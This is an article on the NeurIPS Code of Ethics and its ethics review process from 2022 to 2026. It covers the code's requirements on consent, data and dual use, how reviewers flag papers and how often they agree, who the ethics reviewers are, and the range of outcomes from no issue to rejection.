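# The NeurIPS Code of Ethics and Ethics Review, 2022 to 2026

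## What the Code of Ethics asks of authors

The NeurIPS Code of Ethics sets out how researchers who submit papers to the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) should treat the people and data in their studies, and what they should do about harm their work might cause. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) call NeurIPS "one of the world's largest AI conferences" in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. NeurIPS (2023) counted 13,321 submissions that year, with 12,345 to the main track and 976 to the separate track for datasets and evaluations.

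NeurIPS (2026) describes main-track review in its *Main Track Handbook*. Researchers serving as main reviewers score each paper without knowing who wrote it. An area chair, who oversees the reviews of a group of papers, tells the authors which points matter most. The authors reply in writing, the reviewers and area chair discuss the reply, and the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs compare recommendations across area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the whole process, make the final decisions. Ethics review is an extra round, mainly for papers on which a main reviewer or area chair has raised a concern. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the main reviews as "the sole decision-making process", but it also expects main reviewers to consider the code when they judge papers.

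The code grew out of an experiment in 2020. The program chairs required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, and they piloted ethics review with a pool of 22 reviewers, according to their account in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, analysed the statements in 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words, and about a tenth of the papers in effect opted out. The 2021 program chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist because authors wanted more guidance and more freedom in how they discussed impact.

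That year a committee formed by the general chair, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, also wrote the first public criteria. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that, until then, authors had no published account of what would count as an ethical problem. Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions in the 2021 round, which *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) described as "educational, not prohibitive". A first draft of a provisional code followed in 2022, and NeurIPS adopted the code in April 2023 (NeurIPS, *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, 2024). Samy Bengio, Sasha Luccioni and Inioluwa Deborah Raji chaired the committee and, in *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, presented the text as an initial version that would change with feedback.

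### The Code of Conduct and the paper checklist

The Code of Ethics covers how authors carried out a study and what its results could lead to. An author who pays annotators below the legal minimum, for example, breaks it. A separate document, the *Neural Information Processing Systems Foundation Code of Conduct*, governs the behaviour of everyone at the conference, including sponsors. It covers harassment, disruption of talks, and scientific misconduct such as fabrication and plagiarism. Organisers can warn or expel an offender, bar them from later conferences, or report them to their institution or the police.

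The boundary between the two codes is not that clear. The preamble to the Code of Ethics assigns reproducibility to the Code of Conduct, but the Code of Conduct never mentions it, and the Code of Ethics has its own reproducibility clause. Complaints under either code go to the same hotline. NeurIPS also issued *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024), a policy largely about collusion between authors and reviewers, as part of both codes.

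Authors report their compliance in the paper checklist, a set of sixteen questions on reproducibility, ethics and impact that they answer inside the submission. NeurIPS rejects papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them. In the guidelines online on 13 April 2026, question 9 asks authors whether they have read the Code of Ethics and made sure their research conforms to it. They may answer yes or no, or write an explanation. Authors who have to deviate from the code, for instance because of the law where they work, can explain the deviation there, provided they do not reveal who they are. Main reviewers, area chairs and ethics reviewers see the answers, and the final checklist appears with the published paper.

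A "no" on the checklist is generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS (2021) explained when it introduced the checklist that most of the questions were about transparency, and the current guidelines keep that approach. Question 9 is therefore a self-declaration that allows for exceptions. NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) asked whether the *paper* conformed to the ethics review guidelines. The question now covers the *research*, including things a reader cannot see in the paper, such as what the annotators earned.

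### Prohibitions, requirements and requests

The code, which NeurIPS keeps on a standing web page, has three main parts, covering harm done in the course of research (to participants, or through data), harm that the results might do to society, and measures to reduce harm. Sorting the clauses by their verbs is a better guide to what authors must do than the headings are, because the wording within each part ranges from outright prohibition to a suggestion that authors think about something.

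| Force of the wording | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Refuses or prohibits | Research whose main purpose is deadlier weapons; work that builds on or facilitates illegal activity |
| "Must" or "required" | Fair pay; an institution's review process for human participants; the terms of licensed datasets; extra information when human rights violations prevented legal compliance |
| "Should", with a definite practice | Consent or an explanation; avoiding deprecated datasets; limits on surveillance; safeguards on risky models; disclosure of security flaws |
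| "Should consider" or "should communicate" | Safety, security, discrimination, deception, environmental damage, bias, representativeness of data |

Both prohibitions are narrower than they first look. The weapons clause applies to research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". A paper on tracking moving objects from the air could help a weapons designer, but unless its main aim is to increase lethality, its authors need only consider the possible harm. The handbook gives a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal as an example so clear that reviewers need no ethics expert to recognise it.

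The illegality clause is harder to apply, because the code does not specify whose law counts. *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* tells reviewers that an act may be illegal in one country and legal in another, and that authors may come from places with different rules from the reviewer's. The code also requires authors who could not comply with the law because of human rights violations, such as restrictions on free expression, to give NeurIPS additional information. That requirement would make little sense if breaking any national law ruled a paper out. The word "facilitates" also needs a limit. A paper that exposes a security hole in a deployed system could help a criminal, but the code plainly allows for such papers, since it asks their authors to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners.

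In its human rights clause, NeurIPS "strongly discourage[s]" work that could serve to deny people rights such as privacy, free speech, health or liberty, but authors may still submit such work.

Most of the firm requirements protect people who take part in research. All participants must receive appropriate compensation, and anyone using crowdsourcing or contract labour must pay at least the minimum hourly rate of the region where the work happens. The checklist paraphrases this rule as the minimum wage "in your country". The two rates differ when a laboratory in a rich country hires annotators in a poor one, or the reverse. The code's wording, which uses the worker's location, should take precedence because the checklist cites the code as its authority.

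When researchers or their systems interact directly with participants, authors must also complete any review their institution requires. This is often done by an institutional review board (IRB), a body at a university or company that approves research on human subjects. Where no formal process exists, an equivalent informal review, such as one by peers, is enough. NeurIPS held this position before it adopted the code. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022), in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, reported that the conference did not insist on IRBs because access to them varies so much between countries. The 2023 guidelines ask authors who used an informal review to explain how they protected participants. The code does not define when an informal review is "equivalent", so reviewers have to judge from that explanation.

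The data clauses apply to both public and internal datasets. Datasets should expose as little personally identifiable information as possible unless the people concerned have given informed consent. Authors should not use a deprecated dataset (one that its creators have withdrawn) except to audit or criticise it. The 2023 guidelines give DukeMTMC-ReID as an example of a deprecated dataset. Authors should also assess how well a dataset represents the population it is meant to cover, and support any claim that it is diverse or universal.

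On copyright, the code firmly requires only that authors respect the terms of datasets with defined licences. It treats the wider question of fair use as unsettled. It has no firm rule for data without a clear licence, and the checklist guidelines give "we were unable to find the license for the dataset we used" as a proper justification for answering "no".

The part on societal impact lists eight areas of concern, and for most of them authors should consider the possible harms and then tell readers about them. They should consider whether foreseeable uses could injure people, whether the technology could exclude anyone from healthcare, education or credit, and whether the work would add substantially to greenhouse gas emissions. They should look for bias in their models and data, and say whether their approach could help with fraud, harassment, hate speech or the impersonation of public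 figures. Two areas also call for action. Authors who find a security risk should recommend or build protection against it, and those who want to collect or analyse bulk surveillance data should first consult local law.

Under the checklist guidelines, whether authors should mention a potential harm depends on whether there is a direct path to it from their paper. For example, authors who improve the quality of generative models might point out that the method could produce deepfakes. But authors who present a generic algorithm for optimising neural networks need not mention that it would let someone train a deepfake generator faster.

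The 2023 guidelines also cover cases where the harmful application is only a demonstration. They say that someone who illustrates a general method by classifying people's ethnicity should choose another task, such as classifying birds. When the questionable use cannot be separated from the contribution, as in reconstructing a face from a recording of speech, the guidelines ask whether the scientific merit outweighs the potential harm. This goes further than the code, which does not tell authors to weigh merit against harm.

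### Consent

The consent clause is the clearest example of the code asking for reasons rather than setting a strict rule. Authors who create a dataset from real data about real people should ask for explicit consent "or explain why they were unable to do so". For example, a team that collects several million posts from a public forum cannot practically write to every user, but under the code it can explain this and submit.

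The 2023 guidelines ask authors to state whether they sought permission and what the outcome was. If they did not receive consent, they should explain why using the data might still be ethically appropriate. This is broader than an exception for authors who were factually unable to ask, because whether the use is appropriate is open to argument, and it could cover a team that had the means to ask and chose not to. Neither document sets a threshold for a good enough reason.

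The privacy clause is less strict only for people who have given informed consent, so the forum team, which has no consent, should remove names and other identifying details as far as it can. The consent clause covers only papers that *create* a dataset. A second team that trains a model on the first team's posts therefore does not have to explain consent under that clause, even though reuse gives the people who wrote the posts no extra protection. The data section as a whole applies to every dataset that authors use, so the second team still has to respect the licence, check that the dataset remains available and limit the exposure of personal information.

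### Dual use

Dual use is the possibility that work with a legitimate purpose also serves a harmful one. The code does not ban such work. Under its main clause on the subject, models with a high risk of misuse or dual use should be released with safeguards that allow controlled use, such as a code of conduct that users must accept before getting access. According to the matching checklist question, effective safeguards are hard to provide, and authors should make a good-faith effort.

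The standard example is drug discovery, where machine learning methods for finding medicines can also help design biochemical weapons. The 2023 guidelines note this risk, and the code's reading list includes a paper on it. The weapons clause does not apply to a team that builds such a model to find antibiotics, because lethality is not the team's primary goal. The team should still discuss the danger in the paper and, if it releases the model, control who can use it and how. If it publishes the method but keeps the model private, the clause on release does not apply, although a capable reader might rebuild the model from the description.

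Under the handbook, a paper's failure to discuss dual use is a potentially fixable imperfection. Reviewers may ask for a revision or recommend rejection with encouragement to submit elsewhere.

Other clauses call for openness, which can conflict with controlled release. Authors who release models or other research artefacts should make available what outsiders need to examine them, including code, weights and hyperparameters (the settings chosen for training), and every submission should include enough information to reproduce its results. The code does not rank these demands against controlled release. The checklist guidelines partly resolve the conflict by allowing authors to limit access to a model, for instance to registered users, as long as other researchers have some way to verify the results. This is workable for most models, but if the danger comes from publishing how a model was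 made, it is hard to see how an author could fully satisfy both demands.

### The 2026 handbook version

The 2026 main-track handbook reprints the Code of Ethics with changes that were not on the standing web page on 2 May 2026. Three are more important than the others. Among the smaller changes, the handbook links to the 2024 integrity policy and allows a description of the source code, in place of the code itself, as a way to make results reproducible.

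The first concerns surveillance. The standing page says surveillance should not be used to predict "protected categories", while the handbook names gender, race and sexuality and adds "other protected characteristics". These examples make the rule easier to apply to, say, a system that infers sexuality from camera footage. The 2023 guidelines gave immigration status as an example, but neither version of the code mentions it. A reviewer would have to decide whether immigration status counts as a protected characteristic, and legal systems differ on that.

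The second is a power to investigate compliance at any time, including after acceptance, publication or the conference. Several of the code's requirements concern facts that reviewers cannot check, because they do not know who the authors are and depend on what the authors disclose about wages, consent and institutional approval. If a "yes" to question 9 was false, the evidence may well emerge only after the paper is public, when annotators or data subjects can recognise themselves in it.

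The third is a list of penalties. On the standing page the only stated consequence of a violation is that NeurIPS may refuse to let authors present the work. Under the handbook, NeurIPS may also

- remove the offender from the reviewing system,
- revoke the paper's publication status,
- pass the offender's identity to sister conferences,
- inform the offender's home institution,
- impose sanctions at future NeurIPS conferences.

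NeurIPS had made all three changes by 6 April 2026, when version V2026.1 of the handbook was online (NeurIPS, 2026), and may have made some of them earlier. The investigation clause in V2026.1 was part of the Code of Ethics, but it gave NeurIPS the right to investigate whether authors had adhered to the "Code of Conduct". This wording was still online on 13 April (NeurIPS, 2026). Version V2026.3, which links to a conference blog post of 2 May, corrects it to "Code of Ethics".

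The penalties in the Code of Ethics probably came from another part of the handbook. They include informing "the colluding parties home institutions", although the Code of Ethics is not about collusion, and the same words appear in the handbook's rule against authors and reviewers who secretly cooperate. People accused of collusion or plagiarism can respond before the program chairs decide, but the violations clause of the Code of Ethics contains no such step. The 2024 integrity policy provides for an investigation, a vote by the board of directors and an appeal. However, its section on sanctions refers to breaches of that policy and of the Code of Conduct, so it is unclear whether an author accused of underpaying annotators could rely on that process.

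The code's tone has changed considerably since the provisional version. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues wanted norms to guide and educate "rather than to impose penalties on authors". By spring 2026, an author could lose a published paper under the handbook's version of the code, a penalty the standing web page did not mention.

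## How a paper gets flagged for ethics review

A main reviewer or an area chair flags a paper to send it to ethics review. A flag does not mean that anyone has established a violation. In 2024 NeurIPS told its ethics reviewers to treat a flag as a claim that an ethical concern exists, to confirm or disprove that claim, and to expect that some flagged papers would raise no concern. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers.

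Most flags come from the main reviews. In 2026, main reviewers worked from 29 May to 25 June, and the main period for ethics reviews ran from 6 to 20 July. Authors received their reviews on 22 July. Area chairs should check that reviewers have not overlooked a questionable paper. Concerns can also come up later, when reviewers and authors discuss a paper, and some ethics reviewers stayed available until 13 August for late requests.

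### The ethics question on the 2026 form

Main reviewers fill in a form for each paper, and one of the last questions is about ethical concerns. In the handbook, NeurIPS describes ten boxes. The first is for reviewers who have no concerns or only very minor ones. The second is for a "clear major concern", which the reviewer understands well enough to need no further clarification and explains in the written review. The other eight are for major concerns on which the reviewer would like an expert's opinion:

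- improper research on human subjects
- privacy, consent and copyright in data
- how good and how representative the data are
- safety and security
- unfairness, bias and discrimination
- harassment and deception
- damage to the environment
- human rights, including surveillance

A reviewer requests an ethics review by ticking one or more of these eight boxes. Reviewers report clear violations to the area chair instead, because NeurIPS wants its ethics reviewers to help with questions that the main reviewers cannot settle themselves. The handbook uses the word "flag" for both routes, which could easily confuse someone who reviewed in earlier years, when reviewers were told to flag any paper with ethical issues.

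NeurIPS also asks reviewers who flag a paper not to lower its score before the ethics review. Ethics normally counts towards the overall score, which runs from 1 to 6. A paper with unaddressed ethical considerations should not get a 5 or 6, and may get a 1. Without the rule, a paper could lose marks for a suspicion that an ethics reviewer later dismisses. For example, a reviewer who would give a paper a 5 but suspects that its medical images were collected without consent should tick the privacy box, leave the score at 5, and lower it only if the suspicion proves right. If the paper itself reports that the patients refused consent, the reviewer can lower the score immediately.

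According to the same instruction on the form, requesting an ethics review means that the concern would justify rejection if substantiated. This strict standard is hard to reconcile with how ethics review has worked. Bengio and colleagues reported that most issues raised in the 2021 ethics reviews were not serious enough to prevent publication, and under the 2026 handbook, area chairs must still make sure that "any questionable papers" are flagged. For guidance on when to flag, the form links to the Code of Ethics, which sets out what authors should do but not how serious a concern has to be.

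The datasets track has a fuller version of the rule. In its *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines*, NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to flag a paper only if it appears to raise an issue under the code and they are not confident enough to assess the issue or suggest remedies. For example, a reviewer should flag a paper if its dataset for testing child-safety guardrails seems to lack proper access controls and the reviewer does not know the field's best practices. But a reviewer who notices that a benchmark of news articles includes unfiltered racist or misogynistic content, and who can suggest a solution, should do so in the review instead of flagging the paper.

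Under this test, the decision to flag depends on the reviewer as well as the paper. An expert on access controls would be right to suggest a fix for a child-safety dataset, but a reviewer who knows nothing about them would be right to flag the same dataset.

### Applying the rule to examples

The code prohibits research on making autonomous weapons more lethal, so a reviewer who receives such a paper ticks "clear major concern" and alerts the area chair. A paper that presents a targeting system as a way to reduce civilian casualties would be harder to judge. A reviewer who could not tell whether its main goal was lethality would have good reason to consult an ethics expert, probably by ticking the safety and security box.

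NeurIPS also counts a paper that fails to discuss dual use as a clear case. The omission is easy to see but often not a major fault, so the form does not handle it very well. A reviewer might reasonably tick the first box and mention the omission in the written review.

Reviewers have no separate box to tick for dual use. This matters more when the authors discuss it but the reviewer cannot tell whether their precautions are adequate, for instance when they release a drug-discovery model to anyone who registers. The closest area seems to be safety and security, for which NeurIPS in 2024 gave the examples of misuse of autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes. But deepfakes could equally come under deception and harassment, so two reviewers with the same concern might tick different boxes. Without a separate box, counts of flags by area also cannot show how many papers raised dual-use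 concerns.

The handbook's example of when to request an ethics review is a potentially serious privacy problem that the reviewer is unsure about. Chat logs from which the authors have removed names but not locations might qualify, because judging whether readers could still identify people takes some expertise. If the logs still contained names and phone numbers without anyone's consent, the breach would be clear and the reviewer should contact the area chair instead.

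Reviewers can also apply the 2026 rule to two examples from the 2023 guidelines, which predate the current form. If authors demonstrate a general method by classifying people's ethnicity, a reviewer can ask them to classify birds instead and add a note on possible misuse, without involving an ethics reviewer. Authors cannot upload a revised paper during review, but their reply can include new results, so they could at least show that the method works on birds. But a method that inferred ethnicity from surveillance footage would probably count as a clear violation, because the handbook's version of the code prohibits using surveillance to predict race.

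Authors who reconstruct a person's face from speech cannot switch to a harmless task, so reviewers have to judge whether the paper's merit outweighs its potential harm. A reviewer who specializes in speech processing may not know how accurate a face must be for someone to identify a stranger from it, and so could tick the privacy box, the human rights box or both. An ethics reviewer can advise on how serious the harm is but does not assess scientific merit, so the main reviewers and the area chair still have to weigh the merit against the harm.

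### Do reviewers flag the same papers?

The main criticism of ethics flags is that whether a paper gets an ethics review depends heavily on who reads it. According to Bengio and colleagues, 97% of the papers flagged in 2021 had a flag from just one reviewer, and only 8 had flags from more than one.

The best evidence comes from an experiment the program chairs ran that year, which Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The program chairs randomly chose a tenth of the submissions and assigned each one to two separate committees, each with an area chair and the usual number of reviewers. The committees did not know about the experiment. When the first reviews went out to authors, 882 of the duplicated papers were still under review.

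One set of committees flagged 23 of these 882 papers and the other set flagged 22, but only 3 papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random at the same rates, the expected overlap would have been about 0.6 papers (23 × 22 ÷ 882), and an overlap of three or more would have happened only about 2% of the time. The flags were therefore probably not entirely random, but agreement was still very low, with only 3 (7%) of the 42 flagged papers on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues give the overlap as "a little over 13%", which is the 3 shared papers as a percentage of the 22 or 23 on a single list.

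Some of this disagreement is the ordinary noise of peer review, since the committees also disagreed about which papers to accept. However, they beat chance by a wider margin on acceptance than on flags. They made conflicting accept-or-reject recommendations on 23.0% of the papers, about a third less than the 35.1% expected if they had decided at random at the same acceptance rate. Random flagging would have produced about 44 papers flagged by only one committee, and the actual number was 39, only 11% fewer.

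These figures are rough, because one or two more shared papers would change them considerably. The experiment shows that under the 2021 system, when one committee sent a paper to ethics review, another would usually not have done so. It cannot establish which committee was right about any particular paper.

### Mistaken flags and missed papers

Low agreement could mean reviewers flag papers they should not, miss papers they should flag, or both. The chairs' reports for 2021 and 2022 contain evidence of both.

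In 2021 some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, for example because the results were poorly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which should have gone to the program chairs but which the form mistakenly listed as an ethical issue. Bengio and colleagues' figures imply that neither ethics reviewer found an ethical issue in about 35% of the flagged papers that had two such reviews.

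Luccioni and colleagues reported that main reviewers flagged 419 main-track papers in 2022 but named no area of concern for 115 of them. A manual check of these found no apparent ethical issue in 103, about a quarter of all flagged papers. A year later, NeurIPS published different figures for 2022, with 362 flagged papers, of which 80 had no area and another 38 had "I don't know". The exact share is therefore uncertain, but by either count, reviewers did not say what kind of concern they had for roughly 30% of flagged papers.

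Missed papers are harder to count, since nobody closely checks most unflagged submissions. The 2021 chairs found some by searching late in the process for the names of deprecated datasets, and for papers on surveillance or generating biometric data such as faces and voices. They recommended that future chairs run such searches systematically and earlier. The 2022 chairs also searched for terms such as "surveillance" and "facial recognition" and found papers with clear ethical issues that the main reviewers had not raised. Neither report gives the number of papers found this way.

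Keyword searches are a sensible backup because they do not depend on a reviewer noticing a problem. They work best when a sensitive subject or dataset has a recognisable name. They could miss a paper whose authors underpaid their annotators, for example, because the text may contain none of the search terms.

### Changes to the form and their effects

In 2021, every main reviewer had to answer yes or no to whether a paper needed ethics review. Naming an area of concern was optional, and reviewers could choose "I don't know". From 2023, NeurIPS required main-track reviewers to name at least one area for each paper they flagged and removed the "I don't know" option. This gave the organisers a better idea of which expert to assign, but it did not necessarily make the flags more accurate, because a reviewer with only a vague worry could choose the closest area.

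NeurIPS also added an area for failure to comply with the new Code of Ethics. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reprints one version of the form, which describes this area as a lack of documentation, safeguards, disclosure, licences or legal compliance, so it overlapped with the existing area for legal compliance. Research integrity also remained on the list in 2023, even though the 2021 chairs had said that including plagiarism was an error, and such cases went to the area chairs and program chairs under the 2023 guidelines.

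By 2024, NeurIPS had given its ethics reviewers a new list of eight areas, which follows the code much more closely and leaves out research integrity. The 2026 form uses nearly the same list, but changes "research involving human subjects" to "*improper* research involving human subjects", so a reviewer is less likely to flag a paper merely because people took part in the study. Flagging papers for that reason is a common mistake elsewhere. *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024) reminds reviewers for computational linguistics conferences that using human annotators does not in itself call for an ethics review.

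The instructions to main reviewers changed more slowly than the list. NeurIPS's *2024 Reviewer Guidelines* (2024) and *2025 Reviewer Guidelines* (2025) told them to flag a paper "if there are ethical issues". The 2026 form raises the threshold to significant concerns and separates clear cases from uncertain ones. Alikhani and Prabhakaran had given similar advice two years earlier, saying that reviewers who had already identified a problem with copyright, consent or transparency should generally raise it directly with the authors.

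Luccioni and colleagues reported that ethics reviewers sometimes struggled to work out why a paper had been flagged, and passed on a 2022 proposal to make a comment box compulsory. The 2026 form, as the handbook describes it, still asks for a written explanation only of a clear major concern, and not of the eight kinds of concern that go to ethics reviewers, who need it most. Interviewees in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, disagreed about whether a yes-or-no flag was better than a severity rating, but agreed that a written justification was essential. A compulsory box might not achieve much, though. Alikhani and Prabhakaran found that most flags lacked a real justification, although reviewers had to give one. Many reviewers left the field empty or wrote something like "N/A".

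There is no good evidence that flagging has become more consistent since 2021. NeurIPS does not appear to have repeated the comparison between committees, and its 2023 report gives neither a measure of agreement nor the share of flags that ethics reviewers dismissed. The closest recent evidence comes from another large machine learning conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) read the full review histories of 25 flagged papers and found that for most of the papers, only one of three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. They chose the papers for variety, so this is not an estimate for ICLR as a whole, but it resembles what happened at NeurIPS in 2021. Outsiders cannot easily make the same check at NeurIPS because it publishes the reviews of rejected papers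 only if the authors agree.

The 2026 rule also makes consistency harder to measure. If reviewers flag only what they cannot judge themselves, two committees with different expertise can both follow the rule and still flag different papers. A fairer test would compare how often each committee noticed an ethical problem, regardless of whether it flagged the paper, contacted the area chair or addressed the problem in its reviews.

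## Who the ethics reviewers are and what can happen to a flagged paper

Ethics reviewers are volunteers whom the ethics review chairs recruit separately from the main reviewers. They write comments on a flagged paper for its authors, main reviewers and area chair, but they cannot accept or reject it. In the years for which NeurIPS has published outcomes, ethics reviewers mostly asked authors to discuss or document a problem, and the chairs seldom held a paper back.

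### Recruitment and workload

In 2022 the chairs invited 328 people with expertise in AI ethics to be reviewers, and 128 agreed, according to Luccioni and colleagues. A year later NeurIPS wrote to everyone on that list again and added an open call, and 396 people signed up. Seventy-six volunteers also offered to write missing reviews or take papers at short notice.

For 2026, NeurIPS asked people to nominate themselves as ethics reviewers and to review up to five papers each, either in the two-week main period in July or in the emergency period that followed. The call is open to anyone "able and willing" and lists no required qualifications, although NeurIPS tells main reviewers that an ethics expert will give an opinion on papers they flag.

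| Year | Ethics reviewers | Flagged papers | Flagged papers per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 105 | 265 | 2.5 |
| 2022 | 128 | 474 | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 396 | 502 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 377 | 958 | 2.5 |
| 2025 | 641 | not given | – |

The last column understates the work, because a paper can have more than one ethics reviewer. In 2021 the chairs assigned two to each paper, so each reviewer had four or five papers on average. The NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet does not give the number of reviews per paper. If it was again two, the 377 reviewers averaged about 5.1 papers each, slightly more than the maximum of five the organisers had asked of them. NeurIPS (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers and 21,921 main reviewers but not the number of flagged papers, so the 2025 workload is unknown.

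The chairs also need people with the right expertise. Of the 105 ethics reviewers in 2021, 92 knew about discrimination, bias and fairness, an area in which main reviewers flagged 34 papers. Only 13 knew about legal compliance, which came up in 28 papers. Bengio and colleagues used an algorithm to match papers to expertise while keeping the heaviest workload as low as possible. Even so, 48 of 264 flagged papers received one ethics review instead of two, and 14 received none. NeurIPS did not break down reviewers' expertise in its later reports, so it is hard to tell whether open recruitment has brought in more lawyers.

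### The ethics reviewer's task

Ethics reviewers should confirm or disprove the concern behind a flag and look for problems that the main reviewers missed. They also judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risks, and suggest further measures where appropriate. NeurIPS adds in its 2024 guidelines that a paper does not have to resolve an ethical risk completely.

Suppose a main reviewer flags a dataset of voice recordings for privacy. The ethics reviewer might find that the speakers gave informed consent, which settles the privacy concern, but notice that the authors don't say what they paid their transcribers. If the authors plan to share the recordings only with registered researchers, the ethics reviewer might consider this safeguard sufficient or suggest a licence that also forbids voice cloning.

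The guidelines also ask ethics reviewers to consider whether a concern depends on cultural context and may not apply worldwide. After writing their reviews, the reviewers join the discussion with the authors and the rest of the committee. In 2021 the chairs did not require them to read the whole paper, but many found it difficult to judge the authors' reflection on ethics from the pointers in the paper checklist alone.

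Bengio and colleagues' figures imply that in 2021 the two ethics reviewers of a paper disagreed about whether it had an issue in about 26% of cases, and agreed that it did in about 39%. If they had answered at random at the same overall rates, they would have disagreed in about half. Their agreement was much better than that of the main committees deciding which papers to flag that year. However, both ethics reviewers were responding to the same flag and may have seen each other's comments, which would make them agree more often.

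Ethics reviewers agreed less about whether the authors had acknowledged the issue. They disagreed on about 35% of papers, compared with 46% expected by chance. The form may have confused them. At least one ethics reviewer marked the issue as unacknowledged for 82% of the papers, but for 35% neither thought there was an issue. So for at least 17% of the papers, a reviewer marked an issue as unacknowledged even though neither reviewer thought there was one.

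### Anonymity and publication

Ethics reviewers do not know who wrote a paper, so they usually cannot tell which country's laws applied to the study. The authors and main reviewers do not know who wrote the ethics reviews.

Authors can read and answer the ethics reviews before the decision. If the paper is accepted, NeurIPS publishes the main reviews, including any ethical concerns in them, but lets the authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews.

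Luccioni and colleagues saw a clear educational benefit in publishing ethics reviews, but worried that it could draw unhelpful public attention to the review process. Published reviews have had some educational use. In a 2025 University of Washington course, students wrote their own ethics review of a paper, using published reviews and the authors' replies as examples. The instructors promised to post links to the official NeurIPS reviews afterwards so that students could compare them with their own.

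Publication also makes research on the process possible. The ethics reviews of all accepted papers from 2021 were public, as were those of rejected papers whose authors had opted in. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2022) analysed all 96 public ethics reviews, which covered 50 papers. The ethics reviews of another 215 rejected papers stayed private. Anyone repeating the study under the current rules would also miss accepted papers whose authors kept their ethics reviews private, and these might well include the most contentious ones.

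### Outcomes, from no issue to rejection

In the mildest outcome, the ethics reviewers find no issue, and the main reviewers judge the paper on its other merits.

When ethics reviewers find a problem, they usually advise the authors to write about it. In Liu and colleagues' sample, 51% of ethics reviews recommended identifying or discussing an issue, while 27% recommended steps to reduce the harm. Reviewers asked for additions to the paper in two-thirds of the reviews and for something to be removed in only 6%. One reviewer told the authors that they did not have to "fix" two ethical concerns but should be able to explain how the concerns affected the value of their model.

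Some requests involve much more work. In 2021, ethics reviewers asked authors to run additional experiments, switch to another dataset, restrict access to their data or code, or document their datasets and models.

One paper in Liu and colleagues' sample used 80 Million Tiny Images, a deprecated dataset. An ethics reviewer recommended removing the dataset, and the authors promised to replace it. They explained that they had used it only because a paper at ICLR 2021 had done so. Researchers often copy the set-up of earlier experiments to compare results, which may help explain why deprecated datasets remain in use.

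Under the 2021 process, the chairs checked for the recommended changes only in papers that had been conditionally accepted. The program chairs and ethics review chairs discussed each of these cases and consulted the ethics reviewers on the conditions. They attached ethical conditions to the acceptance of eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. ICLR (2023) tried the same approach with five technically sound papers that were unclear on some ethical points. NeurIPS does not mention conditional acceptance in the ethics review section of its 2026 handbook, but it allows reviewers to ask for changes to the final version of a paper.

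The most severe outcome is rejection. The 2021 program chairs rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds because they and the ethics review chairs thought the authors could not realistically make the required changes before the deadline for final versions. With more time, the chairs might have accepted the paper conditionally. The datasets track also rejected one of its ten papers that went to ethics review that year, partly for ethical reasons.

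The fullest published breakdown of outcomes comes from the datasets track in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues reported that reviewers flagged 81 papers, of which 50 had no apparent ethical issue and 31 had confirmed issues:

| Result | Papers | Share of the 81 flagged papers |
|---|---|---|
| No apparent issue | 50 | 62% |
| Minor issue | 2 | 2% |
| Serious issue | 25 | 31% |
| Severe issue, with the ethics review chairs recommending rejection or conditional acceptance | 4 | 5% |

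The issues that ethics reviewers confirmed were nearly always serious, but even then the chairs usually did not recommend blocking the paper or attaching conditions. The ethics reviewers often asked for better datasheets (structured descriptions of what a dataset contains and how its creators collected it), covering matters such as consent, privacy and outside oversight.

Luccioni and colleagues did not define "serious" or "severe", or report how many of the four papers the track rejected. NeurIPS later reported 112 flagged papers in the track, so the table may not cover all of them. No comparable breakdown exists for the main track in 2022, and the 2023 report and the 2024 and 2025 fact sheets contain no outcomes.

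### Who may reject a paper on ethical grounds

NeurIPS has given the final decision to different people in different years:

| Year | Who advises | Who decides | When rejection is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, datasets track | Ethics review chairs, who give written reasons | Track chairs | Severe issues |
| 2023 | Ethics reviewers | Area chairs | Gross violations of ethical principles |
| 2026, main track | Ethics reviewers | Program chairs | Extreme cases, whatever the paper's scientific quality |

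In its 2023 guidelines, NeurIPS gave area chairs this decision "exclusively". An area chair sees only a small group of papers, so two area chairs could easily have treated similar violations differently. The program chairs can compare cases across the whole main track, so the 2026 rule suits rare and serious decisions better. In its 2026 call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS is less precise and gives the decision to the "program committee", which also includes the main reviewers and area chairs.

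Ethical problems can also lead to a paper's rejection through ordinary review. If a main reviewer marks a paper down for them, the area chair may recommend rejection, so ethics could decide the outcome without the program chairs using their special power. Counting only the papers that the program chairs rejected on ethical grounds would therefore probably underestimate how often ethical problems prevent publication.

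### Education or gatekeeping?

NeurIPS describes ethics review in its 2026 call as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who were then the ethics review chairs, used the same words in their call. Both calls add that NeurIPS may reject papers that grossly violate the code, and that authors whose papers were rejected in the past received substantial guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

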